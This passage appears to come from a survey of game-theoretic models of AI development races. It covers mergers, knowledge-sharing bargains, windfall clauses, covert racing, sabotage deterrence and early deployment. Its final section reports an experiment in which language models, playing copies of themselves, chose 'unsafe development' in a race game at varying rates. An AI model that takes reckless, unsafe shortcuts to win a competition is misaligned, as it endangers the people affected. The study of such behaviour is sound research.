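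A national merger could make an international race worse. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, find it unclear whether having one project would increase or decrease racing between the United States and China. A merged American project might provoke China into slowing it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. But a single project would probably be more secure against theft, although China might also try harder to steal from it.

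In the formula for teams without information, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Suppose that two American teams and one Chinese team race with an enmity of 0.6 and μ = 1, so that the risk is 44%. After a merger of the American teams, the risk would still be 44% if enmity rose to 0.9, lower if it rose less, and higher if it rose more.

An international project would avoid this problem if the main rivals joined. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty for such a project. Forethought also argues in *AGI and World Government* that if the first AGI project could become a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to lead the project. Such a coalition would not include China, so at least two competitors might remain.

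### Competition law

In these models, a merger makes the race safer by reducing competition, which antitrust law is designed to prevent. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and companies that coordinate without merging face legal trouble too. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers suing four AI companies over an alleged slowdown rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs point out that no waiver exists and cite his request as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

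Supporters of joint work can reply that the usual case for competition assumes its harms are small compared with its benefits to customers. That assumption is false if competition substantially raises the chance of a catastrophe. A court would still need a law that let it weigh those harms against the benefits, which is why Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A government project could rest on its own legislation, so the companies would not need a private agreement.

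### Concentrated power and lost checks

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single western project would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, a harm the race models leave out. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, success by a lone team counts as the best possible outcome, whatever the team does with its AI afterwards. Adding a loss for concentrated power could make merging worse than racing. In the race with two teams, a merger raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. If success is worth 1 to the public with two developers and v with only one, the merger benefits the public only if v is above one half.

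Limits on the merged project could keep v high. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought favours a fixed end date, set voting shares for several governments, and major benefits for countries outside the coalition. A narrower merger could cover only the largest training runs. One project would train the underlying models but could not sell anything, and separate companies would compete to build products with them. The project would still control the most powerful models before anyone else saw them, so these limits would work only if outsiders could enforce them.

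The independent checks that rivals provide are harder to replace after a merger. Rival companies can test each other's products, hire employees who object to their employer's practices, and show that a safer method works. A lone project could make a serious mistake that no one outside it knows enough to notice. The model leaves out this danger because it assumes that a team with no rivals knows how to be completely safe.

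Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes internal substitutes. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the project's work, and staff could raise objections anonymously through a process that required them to be resolved. The project would stop at fixed checkpoints until its developers had made a positive case that continuing was safe. These checks would have to withstand pressure from the government, which would want the project to succeed.

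Competition does not guarantee that companies will check each other well either. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the two companies abandoned a deal to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage. Whether a merger weakens oversight therefore depends on how much scrutiny the companies would have given each other if they had stayed separate.

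## Sharing knowledge or the prize

Rivals that refuse to merge can still reduce their incentive to race. A leader can share some of its discoveries with a laggard in return for restraint, or all competitors can agree in advance to give away part of the winnings. The projects stay separate in both cases, so the agreement has to make it unattractive to resume racing.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

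Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology, some of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a similar bargain between two competitors in a technology race that puts both at risk. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

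No outside authority enforces the deal. If either side breaks it, the other retaliates, the laggard by racing again or the leader by no longer sharing. While the deal lasts, the leader needn't worry about losing its lead, and the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for the research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only one of them is developing the dangerous technology.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing can work where a promise of payment would not be credible, though a leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stay out. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in instalments, the laggard would fall further behind with each discovery the leader made, until it had no real chance of winning and the leader could stop paying without starting a race. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance.

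If the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, the laggard stays the same distance behind, and its threat to resume the race is as strong in the tenth year as in the first. The leader's promise is believable because sharing preserves the laggard's ability to punish the leader for breaking it.

What the leader shares therefore matters. Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*: sharing resources, access or profits. A leader that gave a laggard only access to its models could withdraw it later, and the laggard would have learned little about building its own. Sharing profits has the same weakness as paying in instalments. Sharing resources such as computing power would do more to preserve the laggard's threat.

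### Why the gap matters

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of technological leadership are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. To illustrate why with made-up numbers, suppose the prize is worth 10 and the laggard would win a race with probability p. By sharing, the leader loses 2 in advantage but avoids an average loss of 1 from accidents in the laggard's research. The leader therefore gains 10p + 1 − 2 from the deal.

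The shared knowledge is worth 3 to the laggard. If it races instead, it gets a chance at the prize, worth 10p, and ordinary benefits from its own research, worth 0.5 after all costs. It therefore gains 3 − 10p − 0.5 from the deal.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from the deal | Laggard's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 3.0 | −1.5 |

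Both sides accept the deal only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 25%. If its chance is higher, the laggard would rather try to win, and offering it more knowledge would also narrow the gap and make racing more tempting. A laggard with a lower chance would gladly accept, but the leader has too little to fear from it to agree. The race still continues, because the laggard recoups its research spending even when it will almost certainly lose.

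A laggard that was far enough behind would drop out without any deal if its research didn't pay for itself. If the laggard's accidents could cause the leader an average loss of more than 2, the leader would share however far behind the laggard was. A smaller prize can make a deal harder to reach. With a prize of 1.5, the leader would refuse to share even if the laggard had an almost even chance of winning, because the leader would have so little to lose.

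### Cheating on a knowledge-sharing deal

Stafford and Trager also show that these bargains don't require perfect monitoring. A laggard that does secret research still receives the leader's discoveries, but it has to pay for its own work and may cause an accident that reveals the research. Suppose secret research costs 1.2 and gives the laggard a 10% chance of the prize, worth 1. The laggard then loses by cheating even if nobody finds out. If the research cost only 0.5, it would cheat unless the leader had a reasonable chance of catching it.

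The leader can cheat by hiding discoveries. If the laggard can't see what the leader has found, it can't insist on receiving one old discovery for each new one the leader makes. It can still insist on receiving something by fixed dates, and resume the race if the leader misses one. But an honest leader could have a run of bad luck and have nothing left to share.

For AI, it may be harder to find knowledge that is worth having but doesn't bring the laggard much closer to the forbidden technology. The knowledge behind nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons already overlaps, and a method that improves a commercial AI model may improve a dangerous one just as much. If so, each shared discovery would make secret research cheaper and more likely to succeed.

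### Giving away the winnings

A windfall clause shares the prize instead. Under the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add it to the racing-to-the-precipice model. In their version, firms decide whether to join before choosing how much safety to give up.

The clause introduces two numbers. The first is τ, the share of the prize that the winner must donate. The second, d, is the donation enmity, which measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to those causes. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are

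- 1 − τd for the winner;
- (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) for each loser.

The donation goes to the same causes whoever wins, so it adds the same amount to both payoffs. Winning is now better than losing by only (1 − τ)e, instead of e. As a fraction of the winner's payoff, this is

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Firms choose their safety exactly as they would in the original model if enmity had fallen to this level.

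The paper's main example has two firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5. For a donation enmity of 0.3, the formulas give these results.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

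Expected safety rises from 77% to 100%. A firm that has pledged everything gains nothing by beating its rival, so it has no reason to take risks.

### When firms would sign

If the firms pledge the whole prize, each gets 1 − d, where d is donation enmity. Without a clause they would expect 0.58, so they gain by signing if d is below about 0.42. With five firms, the expected payoff without a clause is 0.33, so the limit rises to 0.67. Firms would then sign even if they would rather a rival won and kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues find that the limit also rises with enmity and falls as capability becomes more important, so firms have most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous.

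A firm might still hope that its rivals will sign the clause while it stays out and keeps its own winnings. Bova and colleagues solve this with an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm that stays out gets no benefit from the others' promises. But any firm can block the clause by refusing to sign, and a race in which nobody signs is still an equilibrium, because a single signature would not bring the clause into effect.

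The firms must also keep their promise once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw, because those that know each other's capabilities can often agree on a clause more easily than those that don't. For example, a leader whose safety would otherwise be 0.6 has an expected payoff of 0.6. If the firms pledge 49% of the prize, the leader can take full care without losing the race, and its expected payoff rises to 0.85.

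However, a leader that would gladly sign a new, weaker clause may still want to escape an old, stronger one, because it no longer needs insurance against falling behind. In the main example, with the whole prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.3, the leader gets 0.7. It would do better without the clause whenever its lead was above 0.35, and two firms drawn at random are that far apart 68% of the time. In a tighter and more hostile race, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the leader would want to cancel only 9% of the time.

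Firms therefore need a binding contract, especially in milder races. Even that might not be enough, since a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal action against it. A windfall clause also shares only what the winner can give away, such as profits, so it will do little to reassure a government that fears its rival's military power.

### Why Gan's labs race

Gan's model can be used to compare sharing the prize with sharing knowledge. In it, three competing labs take 18 months if they race and 69 under a common rule. At the end, every surviving lab has a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

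A racing lab wants about 33 times as large a cut in hazard for a month's delay as the common rule requires, because it is competing for the prize and shares the hazard with the other labs. By delaying a month on its own, the lab loses 0.25% of its expected payoff from waiting and another 2.5% from its lower chance of winning the prize. It also reduces only its own third of the danger, so the delay is worthwhile only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If all three labs delay together, each loses only the 0.25% from waiting.

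Gan also removes each force separately.

| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Each lab bears the full hazard of its research, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
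| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

In the case with no contest, speed has no effect on who gets the prize. Labs that agreed to split the prize equally would have the same incentives, so sharing would remove most of the danger in this model. Some danger would remain because each lab would still ignore part of the hazard it created.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the shared-hazard problem is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only the remaining 39%, because the two problems make each other worse. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%.

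Gan set the strength of the contest at the level that would make racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, rather than measuring it. The result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race.

### Publishing every discovery

The labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. They would then work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone together, so no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster.

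Publication also solves the problem of shared hazard. When labs work separately, a lab that does more research gets all the time it saves but bears only a third of the extra hazard it would face if all three did the same. When they publish everything, the lab also gets only a third of the time that all three would save together, so it weighs time against hazard in the same proportion as the common rule does.

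Research continues even at the resulting share of 0.06%. With computing power doubling every six months, that share after 69 months amounts to more computing power than the labs had in total at the start.

Gan presents this as an ideal case and gives three reasons why real releases fall short of it.

- Labs publish late. On his figures, a six-month head start would multiply a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.6.
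- Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the published findings too, and the model leaves them out.

An agreement to publish would also need enforcement. If two labs publish everything and the third publishes nothing, the third has their discoveries as well as its own. Labs would need some way to detect hidden research, just as they would under an agreement to slow down.

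Partial sharing could be worse than secrecy. In the earlier racing-to-the-precipice example, where the leader is 0.3 ahead, publishing enough to reduce the lead to 0.1 would raise the risk of disaster from 70% to 90%. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard gives up the dangerous work in exchange for knowledge, and in Gan's, the labs share so completely that none can lead. But a leader that gives away part of its advantage and gets nothing in return may only make the race closer.

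Companies at the frontier are far from publishing everything. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the most capable models in its cybersecurity tests have consistently been closed. In 2026, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well in these tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

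### Open release and misuse

The main objection to openness is that it also helps people who want to cause harm. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails. AISI warns that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

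How much danger a release adds depends on who could have obtained a similar model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is exp(−λt). This is also the chance that a release makes a difference to the group at that point.

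With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers need an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. After one year, the release makes a difference to 39% of these attackers, 50% of the defenders, and nearly all the opportunists, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards is best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders in 31%, keeping control of the model in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping control is best in 32% of cases. It is also best much more often when opportunistic misuse is severe, in 38% of cases in the top quarter of the range for misuse compared with 2.5% in the bottom quarter.

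The developer in this model already has its AI and decides only whether to release it, so the model leaves out any effect of openness on the race. Gan's model includes that effect but leaves out misuse. We would need a model that includes both to know whether full publication would make the world safer.

Labs could reduce the danger of misuse by publishing their methods without the finished models. Opportunists would then need enough computing power to train their own, though a rich foreign rival could still do so. Labs could also share findings only with each other, but Gan notes that they would have to keep foreign rivals out.

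Sharing only safety research is the least risky option, but it does little to slow the race. If sharing made each lab's safety work 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

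## Secret advances, sabotage and pre-emption

Most of the options discussed so far give rivals ways to cooperate. Rivals can also advance in secret, damage each other's projects, or deploy an unsafe system to get ahead. A model that leaves out these hostile options may underestimate the danger.

### A race the rival cannot see

Suppose that racing openly against a restrained rival has a payoff of only 2, perhaps because customers and governments penalise it. Racing in secret avoids the penalties and has a payoff of 4. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

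| | B restrains | B races openly | B races in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A races openly** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A races in secret** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the developers can only restrain or race openly, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a developer that races against a restrained rival gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, but a developer does better by restraining if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

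The secret option removes the safe equilibrium. Against a restrained rival, a developer gets 4 from racing in secret and 3 from restraint. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 from racing in secret and 0 from restraint. Racing in secret is therefore better than restraint whatever the rival does. In every equilibrium both developers race, openly or secretly, and each gets 1. A modeller who included only the two visible options would wrongly conclude that trust was enough to keep both developers restrained.

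RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) gives two states a similar choice in every period until AGI arrives: comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Before that, each state chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Sytsma and Moon find that if cheating would create a catastrophic risk for both states, that risk partly deters them from cheating. In the table, it would deter a state if it lowered the payoff from a secret race below 3. But a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first will stop only if the other side can detect the cheating.

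Detection also deters less as AGI approaches, because less time remains for punishment. Suppose A and B play the game in the table every round until AGI arrives, and race in every later round once either catches the other cheating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving after each round, a 6% chance of detection per round is enough to deter secret racing. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, the chance of detection must also be 50%. If the chance of arrival is above two-thirds, even certain detection is not enough. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend preparing arrangements well in advance that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct before it.

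They also find that a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying. Restraint therefore depends on whichever state has more to lose from openness. Restraint can fail when one state doubts that the other will be open, even if both would prefer an agreement.

### Mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two countries' economies would grow most if both cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

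A made-up example shows how this can happen. Each country's economy grows by 3 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage takes 2 from the rival's growth and 0.5 from the saboteur's own. A country that cared only about its own growth would never sabotage its rival. But in this example each country also wants to stay ahead, so its payoff is its own growth minus half its rival's.

| | Its own growth | Its rival's growth | Its payoff |
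|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| It alone sabotages | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Its rival alone sabotages | 1 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Both sabotage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sabotage raises a country's payoff by 0.5 whatever its rival does, so both countries choose it and lose most of their growth. With these numbers, sabotage is worthwhile for any country that subtracts more than a quarter of its rival's growth from its own payoff. The prediction that both will choose sabotage therefore depends on both the option to attack and how much each country minds the other's success.

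Repeated play makes the competition worse in Root's analysis, whereas it made lasting restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' analysis. Repetition helps only if an attacked country can still retaliate. In the example above, if the victim can always retaliate, a grim trigger sustains restraint as long as the chance of another round is above 29%. If the first attack leaves the victim unable to respond, the attacker gets 2 in every later round instead of 1.5, and restraint fails however long the race lasts. Each country then also has a reason to attack first.

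Root finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce both make the race less stable. The outlook improves only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on non-proliferation.

### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

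In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the ability to sabotage could keep countries from racing. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it could give that state control over them, and no state would try because all of them would know this. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

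The threat has to be believable, and it becomes more so the more a country fears losing. In the first section's example, B would have got −1 by attacking and 1 by racing, so its threat was not believable. Under MAIM, B is too far behind for racing to help. Suppose an attack leaves B with 1 if A backs down and −10 if war follows. If losing the race is worth 0 to B, it will attack only if it thinks the chance of war is below 9%. If B expects losing to end its independence, and values that at −5, it will attack if it thinks the chance of war is below 55%.

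The threat of an attack can deter A from racing even if the attack is not certain. Suppose A gets 4 from an undisturbed race, 1 if B attacks and 3 from mutual restraint. A will then hold back if it thinks the probability of an attack is more than one-third.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
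- China would then attack American AI projects severely enough to delay them by at least six months;
- the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of 70%, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 60% if both are. Together these imply about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows American development by at least six months. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is more likely than not.

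Critics doubt that a country would carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, says the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country has a sufficient non-nuclear means of attack. China might also expect to catch up quickly, or trust its nuclear arsenal to protect it even from a superintelligent opponent. In the example, either belief would raise B's payoff from losing and so make an attack less likely.

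Delaney replies that a country could start with limited actions and escalate gradually, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that an attacker may need to try the milder steps anyway to find out whether they are enough.

Nobody can say exactly when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A leader could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. A Russian pilot doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down his aircraft, but he is probably more cautious than if he knew that nothing would.

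A rival also has to notice the dash in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this problem, though it predicts that major powers will watch each other closely. A country that misjudges its rival's progress might miss a secret project or start a conflict over a harmless one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and disrupt it.

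States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites operations against Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. But the operations against Germany happened during a war, and in Iran and North Korea the United States acted against a much weaker country, so these cases are weak evidence of how two nuclear superpowers would behave.

The simple model also leaves out each country's choice of how well to protect its own projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks will remain, and the situation will be dangerously unstable. A country that saw its rival's defences improving might attack while it still could. A government that wanted MAIM to last would therefore have to leave its own projects somewhat exposed, which would also make them easier to steal from.

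### The suicide region

Under MAIM, a country that has fallen behind has time to stop the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that such a country can do nothing once the leader has deployed AGI, and concludes that rivals will deploy too early even if they know they are risking a catastrophe.

Two countries decide when to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π, its AGI is safe and worth V, and the other country, the follower, gets a share S of that value. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

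- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader;
- SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower.

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. If S is below one half, leading is better once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

and D has no effect on this threshold. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

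Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A country in this region expects to lose by deploying AGI, but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

For example, suppose that the leader takes everything (S = 0), AGI is safe with probability 0.8, deployment costs 2 and a catastrophe costs each country 50. The suicide region then covers AGI values from 2.5 to 15. If AGI is worth 10, the leader expects −4 and the follower −10, so each country would rather lead than follow. Larger catastrophes widen the region. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe to 100 raises the upper limit to 27.5 and leaves the lower limit at 2.5.

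In a winner-takes-all race, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible. Sharing the prize removes it once the follower's share reaches

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is about 45% in the example. Tan's other remedy is to make the leader liable for an extra 2D if its AGI is unsafe, which is 100 here. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money for a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still help. Under the scheme he proposes, a developer would lose its deposit for deploying AGI without a safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Because that penalty is certain, a deposit of 20 would delay deployment as much as a liability of 100 that applied only if the AGI was unsafe.

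The pressure to deploy increases if each country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first then reduces the expected harm from a catastrophe by 5, which is more than the deployment cost of 2. The country would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, and a larger D would strengthen that preference. Tan attributes similar reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

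### If both rivals can wait

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. A country receives the follower's payoff only after the leader has acted, so each country in the model chooses between deploying an unsafe AGI and letting its rival deploy one.

Adding the option to wait changes the conclusion. We keep the numbers from the example, with AGI worth 10, and assume that two countries that deploy at the same moment are equally likely to be first.

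| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −4 |
| **A deploys** | −4, −10 | −7, −7 |

Mutual deployment is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual waiting. A country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to wait. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 50, this threshold falls to 18%. A larger loss widens the suicide region, but countries in that region can justify waiting with less confidence that their rival will wait.

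The same change affects what to expect after a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes governments fear a larger one. Tan predicts that a warning shot would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or prize-sharing. If both countries can wait, the added fear alone could slow the race.

Tan says his model differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because it begins with the race already under way, when a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". A government that is sure its rival will deploy does face the choice he describes, but by starting there Tan mostly assumes the race that his model predicts.

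Cancellation also requires that a country cannot make a catastrophe less likely by holding back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, holding back does make it less likely. With equal states and little uncertainty, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first, and its AI is safe if it does. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of a catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, so if a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is the better choice even against a racing rival. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research time, but he compares the payoffs at a single moment, which leaves the benefit of another month's research out of the decision.

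Sabotage would change Tan's result too. Suppose AGI is worth 20 in the example, so that the leader expects to gain 4 by deploying it. If the follower could stop the deployment more than two-thirds of the time, and the leader would lose 2 whenever that happened, the leader would expect to lose by deploying. An article for the Lowy Institute uses the suicide region to dismiss deterrence as a "comforting delusion". That conclusion holds only if the follower cannot act in time, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that it can.

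A country could also prepare to survive its rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces. In the example with AGI worth 10, leading is worth 6 more than following, so preparations that raised the follower's payoff by more than 6 would remove the reason to deploy first. A country can make such preparations without its rival's consent, and it would have less reason to attack the leader because it would have less to fear from defeat.

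## What people and AI systems do in race games

The models discussed so far predict what developers would do if they pursued their payoffs consistently. Researchers can also put people or AI systems into a race game and watch what they do. Some of these experiments only let players choose between two buttons, while others let them try anything a referee will accept.

### A laboratory race between people

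Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival technology companies online. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more that round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

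The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players never know which round will be the last. Whoever has taken more steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds faces a 20% risk.

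The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, calculated from these rules.

| Player's plan | Rival's plan | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

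With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who are always unsafe earn slightly more than two who are always safe, so players face no dilemma. With the higher maximums, two players do much better if both stay safe. But a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and it adds little risk even when the maximum is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, 44% from South Africa and 11% from Poland. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. This may be because the gain from one extra unsafe choice is almost the same in both groups, as the table shows. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand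 with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had made one. But when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

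The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often if their own last choice had been safe, but slightly more often if it had been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect.

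Although players in the experiment had only two buttons, many used a strategy that earlier models of this race had often left out. They began with an unsafe choice and then responded to what their rival did. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival, alongside the familiar one that starts safe.

Every player in the laboratory saw each of the rival's moves as soon as the round ended and could respond in the next. In the RAND model, this combination of repeated play and perfect monitoring made a lasting safe equilibrium possible. Yet the players mostly made unsafe choices, even where mutual safety would have paid more than twice as much as mutual recklessness.

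The experiment is weaker evidence about real developers. Its players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and a setback harmed only the winner, so players had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness. Because every player had a rival and the same two choices, the results cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition, or whether players would have used a pause or an agreement.

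### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

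Each model behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found human players in all of them. Claude Opus 5's races fit into two of the patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fit into three. A model with a similar average to people can also play quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was a weak predictor of what this model did.

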